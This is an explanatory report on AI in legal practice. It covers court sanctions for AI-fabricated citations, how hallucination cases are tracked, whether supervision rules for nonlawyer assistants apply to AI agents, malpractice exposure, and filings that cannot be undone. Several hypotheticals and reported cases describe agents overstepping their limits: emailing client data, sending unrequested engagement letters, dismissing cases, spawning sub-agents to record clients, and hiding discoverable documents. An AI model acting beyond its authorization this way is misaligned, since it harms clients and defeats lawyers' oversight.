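The harshest outcomes have followed repeated violations. In early 2026 Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in Manhattan, entered a default judgment, a loss without a trial, against the client of a lawyer who kept filing fabricated citations after warnings. She later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that she said he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. In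 Dayton, Ohio, another federal judge held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline. He called their conduct the "most egregious, inexplicable, and repeated violations" of Rule 11(b) he had seen, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026).

Failla's default judgment is the hardest of these to defend, because the client may have had no idea that anything was wrong. The client can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but that means paying for a second lawsuit to recover what it lost in the first. In the judgment's favor, American law generally holds clients to what their lawyers do in court. An opponent also should not have to pay indefinitely to check invented cases, and fines had not stopped this lawyer.

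### Who pays

The largest sum in a case involving an American lawyer was in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. News reports put it at about $109,700, while Vaquill gives $110,204.38. The lawyers had deleted fake cases from their papers but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The judge called this a cover-up rather than a correction and permanently dismissed their client's claims.

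The Delaware lawyer with the Perplexity trial had done something very similar. He removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He then complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there was "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer has submitted false citations. The lawyer paid only $2,500, about a fortieth of the Oregon total, partly because the Oregon total includes the opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Even so, the two cases suggest that a lawyer cannot confidently predict how much a bad correction will cost.

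Courts have treated firms just as unevenly. In a case over lead paint in Chicago public housing, a judge ordered the lawyer who had used ChatGPT to pay $10,000 and the firm, which was defending the Chicago Housing Authority, to pay $49,500. In Delaware the firm paid nothing, although that court's Rule 11 has the same provision on joint responsibility as the federal rule.

A written ban on AI does not protect a firm very well. ComplexDiscovery describes an appeal in which a firm told the court that it barred employees from drafting legal documents with AI and trained them on the policy every year, but did not attach the policy. The firm proposed keeping its brief on file with the bad citations blacked out. The judges called this "effectively no sanction at all", struck the whole brief and referred the matter to disciplinary counsel.

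When a court strikes a brief to punish a lawyer, the client also loses the argument, at least until the court accepts a new brief. Courts can also make clients pay. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the *Ader* case, in which the court ordered the defendants as well as their lawyer to pay the plaintiff's costs for the delay caused by fake quotations. A client can also lose its chosen lawyer. *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* (Law360) reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

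The lawyer usually pays the fine, while the client faces delay, loses the argument and, in the worst cases, loses the lawsuit. The fine is often the smaller harm, since a $3,000 penalty is much less serious than losing a claim for good.

### England and Wales

The leading English decision is *Ayinde*, which the High Court decided in June 2025. A barrister (a lawyer who specialises in advocacy) had drafted a homeless man's claim against a London council and cited five cases that did not exist. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre acting for the man to pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, and the High Court did not accept her explanation of where the cases had come from.

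The court heard a second case at the same time, a claim for about £90 million against a bank. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The client had researched the law himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had put the results before the court without checking them. Clients usually rely on their lawyers for legal research, but the solicitor's duty was the same when he relied on his client. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also warned that submitting false material could amount to contempt of court, and that the worst cases could be referred to the police.

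The warning has not stopped such filings. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. By late October, Lee had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases across the United Kingdom (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

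One of the 25 concerned a police officer rather than a lawyer. The officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would move the judge to tears and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but it refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. A check for fabricated citations would not have flagged the statement.

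### What the Charlotin database counts

Most claims about the scale of the problem rely on a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. On October 10, 2026, it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill. Williams's figure is slightly higher, probably because it comes from a later version of the list.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone relied on material AI had made up. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this "a judgment call on my part".

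Not all the entries are sanctions, and most do not involve lawyers. In the data it downloaded, Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. Of those 587, Charlotin marked 116 as leading to a professional sanction, and 158 listed a sum above one dollar, with a median of $3,000. The large awards that make the news are therefore unusual, and a court may do no more than warn the lawyer.

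The American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These counts do not show whether lawyers or their software are becoming less reliable, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted papers lawyers filed. If the use of AI grows quickly, the number of cases can rise even as AI-assisted papers become more accurate. Williams's sample of federal complaints suggests that use has grown quickly.

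Judges and lawyers have also become better at spotting invented cases. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that this explains a rise from 149 hallucination cases to 690 in about six months, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. The objection is reasonable but not strong. Lawyers have little reason to reread the briefs in a lawsuit that ended two years ago, so better detection would mostly reveal new cases.

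An error can also escape notice in a live case. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a defendant asked a court to send a dispute to arbitration and cited several cases that did not exist. The plaintiff's lawyer did not mention them. The judge found them while reviewing the briefs and asked the plaintiff's lawyer why they had gone undiscovered until then. The case would not have been counted if the judge had been less careful or the parties had settled before anyone looked.

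Anyone with a legal database can show that a cited case does not exist. It takes skill to show that a real case does not support the point, and more skill to notice that a brief omits an important case. A list built from judges' findings will therefore overrepresent nonexistent cases compared with the other two errors.

These lists can also overcount. Newsroom America reports that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, counted the Nebraska case as an AI incident even though the court had not found that AI was responsible. Charlotin includes a few unconfirmed cases, but he warns readers about this.

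The data are also weak on which tools cause the errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people who filed these papers most often used chatbots. That may be right, but only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries that Vaquill examined named a tool. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, while 30 to 40 named products sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw or Lexis. The lower count for specialist tools does not show that they are safer, because far fewer people may use them for drafting.

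Controlled tests answer that question better. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The researchers could calculate an error rate because they knew how many questions they had asked. But they tested products from 2024, and the models behind such products have improved a great deal since.

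### Whether these cases apply to agents

A news search in early December 2026 found no decision in which an AI agent had filed, served or signed a document without a person's approval. This is limited evidence, because it was only one search and the docket would show such a filing as an ordinary one from a lawyer's account. The closest result concerned a disbarred Florida lawyer representing himself. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that an appeals court stopped him from filing his own papers in the case after he had allegedly overwhelmed a trial court with them. AI had generated many of the documents, but he submitted them himself.

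People also appear to have submitted the papers in the other cases. In New Mexico, the lawyer admitted signing and filing the brief. In *Mata*, one lawyer filed what another had prepared. The English solicitor submitted his client's research. Reports of the remaining cases treat the lawyers as responsible for the submission and do not mention software with access to a court portal. These cases are therefore evidence about drafting tools and the people who trusted them.

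Charlotin's list would not reveal an agent's mistakes even if they were common. He records the type of party, the AI tool, the invented material and the outcome, but not how a document reached the court. The list also covers only cases in which AI made something up, so it would leave out a case where an agent filed an accurate motion that the client had decided against, or served the right papers on the wrong company.

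The duty behind the sanctions still applies when an agent files the document. The judges in these cases did not ask whether the lawyer had typed the false sentence. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, the judge held the prosecutor responsible for what he had presented to the court, regardless of how the errors had got into the brief. If a lawyer cannot blame a paralegal whose job was to check the citations, it should be even harder to blame software that nobody was watching. A lawyer who gave an agent an e-filing account and never looked at what it filed might be guilty of the "conscious avoidance" that the judge found in *Mata*.

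But a court would have to ask different questions about the facts. In the drafting cases, the failure is easy to identify because the lawyer could have read the finished document before filing it. When an agent files by itself, the lawyer may never have seen the document. The mistake may have happened weeks earlier, when someone gave the agent a password or wrote a loose instruction. Will's order gives some idea of what a judge might ask. She asked who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, what the firm's AI policy was and how it had been communicated, and what technical safeguards the firm had or planned to introduce. A firm that uses an agent should be able to answer those questions before anything goes wrong.

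Agents may also make different mistakes from chatbots. An agent that can search a legal database may cite fewer imaginary cases than a chatbot working from memory, because it can look each one up. But it could also file in the wrong case, file the same motion twice or send a confidential draft to the other side, which a chatbot cannot do. Nobody can estimate from the sanctions decisions how often an agent would make any of these mistakes. Outside legal practice, Bureau of AI lists a suit that California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November 2026 over agents that allegedly exceeded their limits during testing. The suit is a reason to take the risk seriously, though agents' behavior in such a test is weak evidence of how often one would misuse a court portal.

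Judges have been most lenient with lawyers who found their errors early and reported them immediately. Lawyers can do this only if they know what has been filed in their name, so every notice of such a filing should go to a person as well as to the agent.

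## Whether supervising an AI agent is like supervising an assistant

ABA Model Rule 5.3 governs how lawyers supervise help from nonlawyers, such as a secretary who sends letters, a paralegal who prepares forms or an outside company that copies exhibits. Much of the bar guidance on AI starts from this rule. The comparison is attractive because lawyers already know how to supervise a paralegal, and a lawyer who did so reasonably does not ordinarily face discipline if the paralegal still makes a mistake. A lawyer who wants the same treatment for an agent's mistake needs to know whether the rule covers software.

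### What Rule 5.3 requires

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* is a typical state version, with separate duties for managers and direct supervisors.

Partners and other managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures "giving reasonable assurance" that nonlawyers act compatibly with a lawyer's professional obligations. In a bankruptcy practice, these might include a policy on who may use the e-filing account and training on confidentiality. A lawyer with direct authority over a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person acts compatibly with those obligations. This involves closer supervision, such as telling a new paralegal not to quote fees and reading her first few letters to clients.

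The rule also makes lawyers responsible for some of what a nonlawyer does, if the same act by a lawyer would break the conduct rules. Suppose a paralegal emails a client's tax return to a creditor's lawyer. Her supervisor is responsible for the disclosure if he ordered it, or if he learned exactly what she had sent and approved it. He is also responsible if he found out while the harm could still be limited, for example by asking the recipient to delete the file, and he took no reasonable steps to limit it. The same applies to the firm's managers. If none of these lawyers knew until the creditor had used the figures, they are not responsible for the disclosure itself, though a disciplinary body can still ask whether they trained her properly.

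Rule 5.1 sets similar duties toward other lawyers. If an associate starts an agent, the partner in charge has to supervise the associate, regardless of how Rule 5.3 applies to the software.

These rules require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to supervise, so the National Law Review article overstates the duty when it calls it "absolute", whether the assistant is a first-year associate or an AI agent. The article is more convincing in its example of an agent that misapplies a filter for privileged material and leaves a key document out of what the firm must hand over. A lawyer cannot satisfy the judge by blaming the algorithm. But the judge would be enforcing the court's own rules on exchanging evidence, which do not depend on how well the lawyer supervised the work.

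### From "assistants" to "assistance"

In 2012, the ABA extended the rule's comments (the explanatory notes that follow each rule) to technology-enabled services and changed the last word of the rule's title from "Assistants" to "Assistance". Meyers and Adler note that a companion resolution added technological competence to the comments on Rule 1.1, the competence rule.

The ABA adopted the new title mostly in response to outsourcing, not to invite lawyers to treat software as the assistant. The notes to Vermont's version, *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3*, explain that lawyers increasingly hired "persons and entities" outside the firm, including vendors that store client information. The comments give the examples of an investigative service, a company that builds a document database, a printing or scanning service and internet storage. Businesses provide all of these services, and none of them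 decides what to do next in a client's case. Minnesota has the same examples under the old title, so the new title probably matters less than the comments.

Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's 2024 opinion on generative AI, applies Rules 5.1 and 5.3 mainly to the people who use the tools, and does not call the tool itself a nonlawyer assistant. Managers must set clear policies on which uses the firm permits. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff follow the conduct rules when they use AI, and must see that they are trained. If an outside company is involved, the lawyer must look into its competence and handling of confidential information, as with any other contractor. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task.

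Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, considers guidance of this kind generally sound but written for firms with staff to carry it out. At a large firm, a partner convenes a working group, IT security reviews the vendor's contract and the general counsel drafts the policy. A lawyer in solo practice does all of this alone and has no colleague to notice when an agent makes a mistake.

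### Whether an agent fits the text

The argument for bringing an agent under Rule 5.3 has four premises:

1. The rule covers any nonlawyer whom a lawyer employs, retains or associates with.
2. An AI agent that works on a firm's cases is such a nonlawyer.
3. The agent's actions are conduct that one can measure against a lawyer's professional obligations.
4. At least one lawyer has direct authority over the agent.

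If all four are true, that lawyer must make reasonable efforts to keep the agent's actions within the conduct rules.

The rule is broad. Its comments cover independent contractors and outside services, so an agent is not exempt merely because the firm rents it.

It is much harder to show that an agent is a nonlawyer in the rule's sense. The text refers to "the person's conduct" and to the firm "in which the person is employed". A legal person need not be human, since companies are persons for many purposes, but unlike software, a company can make contracts and pay damages. The 2012 comments do not settle the matter, because the ABA treats the text of each rule as authoritative and the comments only as guides.

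The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024), on generative AI, acknowledges that Florida's rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as "a person", but finds that many of the standards for such assistants "provide useful guidance" for AI. This argument by analogy works even if the software is not a person. It also extends the limits on delegation to AI. A Florida lawyer may not let a paralegal negotiate a claim, and the opinion concludes that generative AI may not do so either.

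Comparing an agent's actions with a lawyer's obligations is usually easy. A tax return sent to the wrong party is a disclosure, whoever sent it. The comparison is harder when a rule depends on state of mind. Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court, and there is no settled way to decide whether an agent knew that a sentence in its motion was false. A disciplinary body could probably avoid that question by asking what the lawyer who signed the motion knew.

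Authority over an agent may be split among several people. An associate writes the instruction, an IT manager decides which mailboxes the agent can open, and the vendor changes the underlying model. The associate may be unable to see or restrict the agent's permissions. A firm can solve this by giving one lawyer the power to limit and stop the agent.

The argument therefore works as an analogy but not as a literal reading of the rule, mainly because of the word "person". The analogy is enough to guide a careful lawyer, but it may not be enough to discipline a lawyer who was careless and objects that the rule does not mention software.

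### What exactly the lawyer supervises

On the simplest reading, the agent is itself the assistance that the lawyer must supervise. The Florida Bar and the law professor Michael Murray both come close to this view. Murray's *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy* (2026) extends the duty of supervision to "digital associates" and the vendors that supply them. Thomson Reuters' *Ethical requirements* describes legal AI tools as "supervised assistants". That description suits the company, which sells such tools, because it leaves the supervising to the customer.

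The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, groups nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems under one supervision guideline. A separate guideline covers agentic AI and "Systems Authorized to Act", so the association apparently thought agents needed guidance beyond the supervision guideline.

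Another reading is that the lawyer supervises the vendor. The main support is the Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-208, *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), which covers chatbots that talk to potential clients. The opinion applies Rule 5.3 to outside companies that provide chatbot services, and suggests that lawyers check their references, security policies and hiring practices. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar blog, concludes that under the opinion, lawyers supervise the service provider and the agent is not treated as an "assistant".

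That describes most of the opinion, but not the part on agents. There the Oregon State Bar considers a chatbot that can send an email or a letter without specific prompting, and says it would be prudent, because of Rule 5.3, to require a lawyer's approval. Checking a vendor's references is no substitute for that approval. Elsewhere the opinion describes an agent that sends an engagement letter because this seems to further its goal of signing up a client. The recipient might reasonably believe that she now has a lawyer. The danger comes from what the agent does, so choosing a reputable vendor would not remove it.

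The vendor reading has another gap. A firm that builds its own agent on a freely available model may have no vendor to supervise.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats supervising software as part of a lawyer's own competence. A footnote explains that the guidance uses "supervise" in the ordinary sense except when it refers to Rules 5.1 to 5.3, and that competence requires a lawyer "to supervise technological agents". The guidance under Rules 5.1 to 5.3 is about people. Managers must set policies and train their staff, and a junior lawyer must not use an agent improperly even if a senior lawyer says to.

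The State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3*, a memo on the guidance, divides this competence into understanding the system before using it and judging its results independently afterward. On this reading, the agent is closer to equipment than to staff, so a lawyer who operates it badly has practised badly and cannot share the blame with an assistant.

### When an agent errs despite precautions

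Suppose the Tampa bankruptcy firm tests its agent for a month, lets it email only addresses in the client's file, and has a paralegal read a sample of its messages every day. One night the agent sends a client's tax return to a creditor's lawyer, whose address is in the file. The supervising lawyer finds out at nine the next morning and immediately asks the recipient to delete the return.

If the agent counts as an assistant, the lawyer should not face discipline, because he made reasonable efforts to supervise it, did not order or approve the email, and acted as soon as he knew about it. If it counts as a vendor's service, he should not face discipline either, provided he looked into the vendor properly. If it counts as equipment, there is no assistant's mistake to excuse, and the outcome depends on whether he set it up competently. The tests and daily samples suggest that he did, though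 a strict reviewer might ask why the agent could write to creditors at all.

The choice of reading matters more when somebody was careless. The table shows how each reading applies to three lapses. Other duties, such as confidentiality, may also apply.

| Lapse | Agent as assistant | Vendor as assistant | Agent as equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer gives a reputable vendor's agent a careless instruction | The lawyer breaks Rule 5.3 | No breach of Rule 5.3 | The lawyer may break Rule 1.1 |
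| A lawyer never looks into the vendor, which leaks client files | The lawyer probably breaks Rule 5.3 | The lawyer breaks Rule 5.3 | The lawyer may break Rule 1.1 |
| Partners buy an agent and set no limits, and an associate uses it as told | The partners break Rule 5.3 | The partners break Rule 5.3 only if they neglected the vendor | The partners may break Rule 5.1 by leaving the associate without a policy |

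The word "may" appears in the last column partly because states define competence differently. The ABA's Rule 1.1 requires competent representation. California's version prohibits a lawyer from failing to act competently "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly", so a single ordinary mistake does not violate it. Treating the agent as equipment may therefore be the most lenient reading in California for a single error, even though it sounds strict. If an agent makes the same error in thirty cases, a disciplinary body would have to decide whether the lawyer failed once or thirty times.

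California lawyers would have a separate problem with the tax return, because the state's guidance requires human review before an agent sends client information outside the firm and forbids agents to file documents on their own. None of these readings protects a lawyer who signs a false brief, because the signer's duty under Rule 11 is personal.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Meyers and Adler stress that an AI agent has no licence to lose, which is also true of a paralegal. Under the comments to Rule 5.3, lawyers should take account of the fact that nonlawyers lack legal training and "are not subject to professional discipline". The missing licence is therefore a reason to apply Rule 5.3, or something like it, to agents.

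A more important difference is that an agent has no legal duty to the firm. An employee is legally required to tell the employer things the employer would want to know, so a paralegal who realises that she emailed the wrong person is supposed to speak up. A vendor can design an agent to report problems, but it will report only those it detects. This matters under Rule 5.3 because a lawyer answers for a nonlawyer's conduct mainly when the lawyer knows about it. If an agent reports nothing, its supervisor could remain unaware of a mistake and so avoid responsibility under that part of the rule. A disciplinary body would then have to rely on the duty of reasonable efforts and ask why the firm had no way of finding out.

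An agent's speed makes supervision harder. If a paralegal prepares three petitions a day, her supervisor can catch a mistake in the first before she repeats it in the fourth. An agent might prepare fifty overnight, and all of them may contain the mistake before the lawyer notices it. Most of the useful supervision therefore has to come earlier, when the firm decides what the agent may work on.

An agent also tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose it treats clients who are paid every two weeks as if they were paid twice a month. It would calculate the annual income of a client who earns $2,000 per paycheck as $48,000, from 24 paychecks, instead of $52,000, from 26. A tired paralegal might make this mistake once, but the agent could make it in every such case until someone noticed.

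Checking a small random sample of an agent's work will usually reveal an error it makes often, but will probably miss a rare one. If the agent miscalculates income in 40% of a firm's petitions, a reviewer who recalculates it in five random petitions has a 92% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.6⁵). If the agent makes the mistake in 2% of them, the chance is less than 10%.

A good record also means less for an agent than for a person. A lawyer can reasonably watch a paralegal less closely after ten years of good work, and under the comments to Rule 5.3 the duty toward outside help depends partly on its "education, experience and reputation". But a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight, and the new model may be better on average but worse at a particular task, such as reading pay stubs. The State Bar of California therefore expects lawyers to reassess a system periodically,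 including when they give it a new kind of legal task, and the Oregon State Bar expects them to revisit the evaluation they made when they bought it. The firm should ask the vendor for notice of updates so that it knows when to reassess.

### Supervising decisions as well as documents

A lawyer who supervises a paralegal mostly reads finished work. Meyers and Adler argue that this is not enough for an agent, because the lawyer now supervises "a system of delegated decisions". In their view, the existing rules cover the tool but not the whole workflow.

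The Tampa petition illustrates their point. Before the petition exists, the agent has decided which pay stubs count, which property to list and when the file is complete. If it wrongly discards a pay stub as a duplicate, every later figure will agree with the wrong total, so a lawyer who reads only the finished petition will find no inconsistency.

Robert quotes a more ordinary example from the Florida Bar's proposed opinion on agents. A lawyer asks an agent to manage a calendar, and the agent assigns other agents to review emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people attending and develop agendas. The lawyer only asked for calendar management and may not have realised that it involved recording clients. A bar committee was due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring.

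Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticises a draft comment to California's Rule 1.1 on similar grounds. The draft would require a lawyer to verify any AI "output" before relying on it, and the article argues that the word most naturally means the final product. The objection is weaker against the state's practical guidance, which makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "decisions" as well as outputs. But if that means approving each of the four hundred small steps an agent might take to prepare a petition, a lawyer would be better off without the agent.

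Murray considers the established principles of legal ethics "the primary and sufficient guideposts", and sees the challenge as applying them carefully to new technology. ACC Docket's *GenAI and the In-house Counsel’s Duty of Supervision*, written for companies' own lawyers, takes much the same position. In one of Murray's scenarios, a junior lawyer at a firm with no AI policy uses a poorly supervised agent to search for documents the opponent is entitled to see, and the agent systematically hides some of them. Murray lists Rules 5.1 and 5.3 among those at stake. This case is easy because a firm without a policy has hardly made reasonable efforts. The rules would be much harder to apply if the firm had a sensible policy and its agent hid the documents anyway.

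A New York City Bar Association committee has called for a national framework on AI within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

Murray is more persuasive on the basic duties. Rule 5.3 already requires managers to think about systems, because their duty concerns measures across the firm rather than single documents. A disciplinary body could use it to examine how a firm divides decisions between its agent and its lawyers. But Meyers and Adler are right that the rules give firms little help with that division. An amended comment could specify whether software counts as nonlawyer assistance and which decisions a lawyer must keep, and it would be a much smaller change than a new set of rules.

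### Who pays for the mistake

Professional discipline does not usually compensate the client, so a client who loses money because of an AI agent's mistake will usually have to sue for malpractice and prove that the lawyer was careless and that this caused the loss. A breach of the conduct rules can help prove carelessness, but does not by itself entitle the client to damages.

Comparing an AI agent to an assistant protects a careful lawyer from discipline but could cost the firm more in malpractice damages. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer supervised well. In *In re Estate of Divine* (1994), an Illinois appeals court recognised that a lawyer could face a malpractice suit based on a paralegal's conduct. If courts treated an agent like an employee, a firm might have to pay for the agent's errors no matter how carefully it had tested the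 software. If they treated the agent as equipment, the client would have to prove that someone at the firm had chosen, configured or monitored it badly. The law on this is unsettled.

A lawyer cannot easily shift the loss to the client in advance. ABA Model Rule 1.8(h) allows an agreement limiting future malpractice liability only if an independent lawyer represents the client in making it, and few people filing for bankruptcy could afford one.

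Malpractice insurance may cover the loss. These policies generally cover negligence in "professional services", so a policy that does not mention AI would probably cover an agent's error in a client's case much as it would a paralegal's. Most policies exclude fines and sanctions, so the lawyer or firm pays those.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to remove generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company. This matters little for malpractice, because a law firm's general liability policy usually excludes professional services. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a more worrying exclusion for professional liability policies, among others, which rules out claims arising from almost any use of AI. Such a clause could remove most of a firm's cover if its agent works on every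 case. It is unclear how many lawyers' policies contain one, so a firm should check its own at each renewal.

Repeated errors create another problem because many policies treat related mistakes as a single claim. Suppose the paycheck error costs fifty clients $8,000 each, or $400,000 in total. If the insurer treats the losses as one claim and the policy covers up to $250,000 per claim, the firm must pay at least $150,000 itself. If the insurer treats them as fifty claims, each with a $10,000 deductible, the insurer pays nothing because each loss is smaller than the deductible.

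The firm could try to recover the money from the vendor. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the results will be accurate, and cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. A firm that pays $500 a month under such a contract could recover no more than $6,000 of the $400,000. The Florida Bar advises lawyers to look into any limits on an AI provider's liability. The vendor may also blame the company whose model it uses. The Oregon State Bar warns that a product may depend on software from other vendors, and recommends investigating those vendors too.

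Clients would have trouble suing the vendor directly. They usually have no contract with it, and many states restrict negligence suits over purely financial losses.

A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap, notice of updates and access to the agent's logs. A solo lawyer usually has to accept the standard terms. Oregon requires lawyers in private practice to carry malpractice coverage, but most states do not. A client who wins a malpractice case against a solo lawyer with no insurance and few assets may collect very little.

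## Deadlines and filings that cannot be undone

Courts let lawyers correct many mistakes. A lawyer can replace a flawed complaint in the first weeks of a case without permission, but if an appeal is filed two months late, the court may have no power to hear it. A firm that gives work to an AI agent should know in advance which mistakes it could correct, because even a rare error is hard to accept if it ends the client's case.

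### Three classes of step

Steps in a lawsuit fall into three classes, depending on what it takes to undo them:

- A step is freely correctable if the party who took it can put it right alone and at little expense.
- It is correctable with leave or at a cost if the party needs the judge's permission (which lawyers call leave) or the opponent's consent, or must pay to start again.
- It is final if nobody can restore the earlier position, or if a court will do so only in exceptional circumstances.

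The same classes apply to omissions. An agent can harm a client by dismissing a lawsuit the client wanted to continue, or by doing nothing on the last day for an appeal. An approval gate, which stops the software until a named person approves the exact act, could catch the dismissal but not the missed appeal, because an agent does not request approval for a step it has overlooked.

A step can also become harder to correct over time. Under Rule 15(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff may amend a complaint once without permission, until 21 days after the defendant serves an answer or one of several motions challenging it. After that, the plaintiff needs the opponent's written consent or the judge's permission. Judges usually give permission early in a case, but if an agent uses that one amendment to fix a misspelled name, the lawyer will need consent or permission to make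 any important change later.

Paperwork is easier to correct in bankruptcy. The woman in Tampa can amend her schedules at any time before her case closes, but a judge will dismiss the case only for cause. If she files again within a year of a dismissal, most of her protection from creditors lapses after 30 days unless the court extends it.

### Dismissing a case by notice

A plaintiff can end a federal lawsuit by filing a one-page notice of dismissal before the defendant serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial). Under Rule 41(a)(1), the notice takes effect on filing, without a judge's approval.

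The first dismissal is ordinarily "without prejudice", which means that the plaintiff may sue again but must pay another filing fee and may have to pay the defendant's costs from the first case. The greater danger is that the limitation period, the time the law allows for starting a lawsuit, will have expired, because courts generally treat a dismissed case as if the plaintiff had never filed it. Suppose a cyclist injured on January 15, 2025, has two years to sue, and her lawyer files in June 2026. If an agent dismisses the case by mistake in December 2026, the lawyer can file again before January 15, 2027, but if the agent dismisses it in February 2027, a new lawsuit would be too late.

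Under the two-dismissal rule, a notice of dismissal counts as a decision on the merits if the plaintiff has already dismissed a case based on the same claim in any federal or state court. The plaintiff ordinarily cannot bring the claim again after that.

An agent could break this rule while doing something sensible. Suppose it finds that a complaint against an employer is in the wrong federal district, files a notice of dismissal and prepares to file again in the right one. The agent has no record that the client's previous lawyer sued the same employer in state court and dismissed that case by notice. With this second dismissal by notice, the client has lost the claim. Asking the judge for an order of dismissal would have been safer, because that kind of dismissal is without prejudice unless the order says otherwise. But a notice is quicker and needs no permission, so an agent trying to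 be efficient may well choose it.

A mistaken dismissal can sometimes be undone. In *Waetzig v. Halliburton* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a judge may use Rule 60(b) to reopen a case that the plaintiff dismissed without prejudice. The rule allows relief for mistake or excusable neglect, among other reasons, though the judge can refuse. A plaintiff who relies on either of those two reasons must ask within a reasonable time and no later than a year after the dismissal.

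Courts also disagree about what a plaintiff may dismiss under Rule 41. Some allow dismissal only of a whole case, or of all the claims against one defendant. The rules committee of the federal courts' policy-making body, the Judicial Conference (2026), has recommended an amendment that would let a plaintiff dismiss a single claim. The amendment could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an agent told to drop one claim may need to file a notice of dismissal in one court and an amended complaint in another.

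### Publishing private information

Under Federal Rule 5.2, a public filing may include only the last four digits of a Social Security or bank account number, only the year of a person's birth, and only a child's initials. If an agent uploads a client's pay stubs with her full Social Security number, the firm can ask the court to restrict access and accept a redacted copy. That corrects the docket but does not retrieve the number from anyone who has already downloaded the filing, which can happen within minutes.

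The client may also have waived the rule's protection, which a person does by filing her own information unredacted and not under seal. The committee that wrote the rule said that someone who does this by mistake may ask the court for relief. Somebody has to notice the mistake and ask, but a judge would probably be sympathetic if the firm's software had made it.

The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would require filers in civil cases to remove Social Security numbers completely and refer to children by pseudonyms instead of initials. It would also state explicitly that the rule covers exhibits and attachments, where an agent assembling a packet from a client's folder is most likely to miss something that needs redacting. The bankruptcy version would still allow the last four digits of a Social Security number. The changes cannot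 take effect before December 2028, but if they do take effect, a firm that handles both kinds of case will need two sets of redaction instructions.

### Letting time run out

A missed limitation period is usually final, although a defendant who doesn't raise the missed deadline can lose that defence. Judges sometimes pause the period in extraordinary circumstances, but a lawyer's ordinary carelessness seldom qualifies.

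A missed answer is easier to repair. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit in time, the plaintiff can ask the clerk to record a default. Under the current rule, the clerk "must" do so, but the August 2026 draft would let the clerk refer the request to a judge instead. A judge can set aside a default for good cause, but once the court has entered a default judgment, a defendant who wants it set aside must meet the stricter requirements of Rule 60(b).

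A party that misses the deadline to appeal has only a short time to correct the mistake. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) reproduces the federal rule. In most civil cases, the losing party has 30 days from the entry of judgment to file a notice of appeal, a short paper that starts the appeal. All parties have 60 days if the United States, or one of its agencies or officers, is a party. A party can still ask the trial judge for more time during the 30 days after the deadline. After that, it has almost no options.

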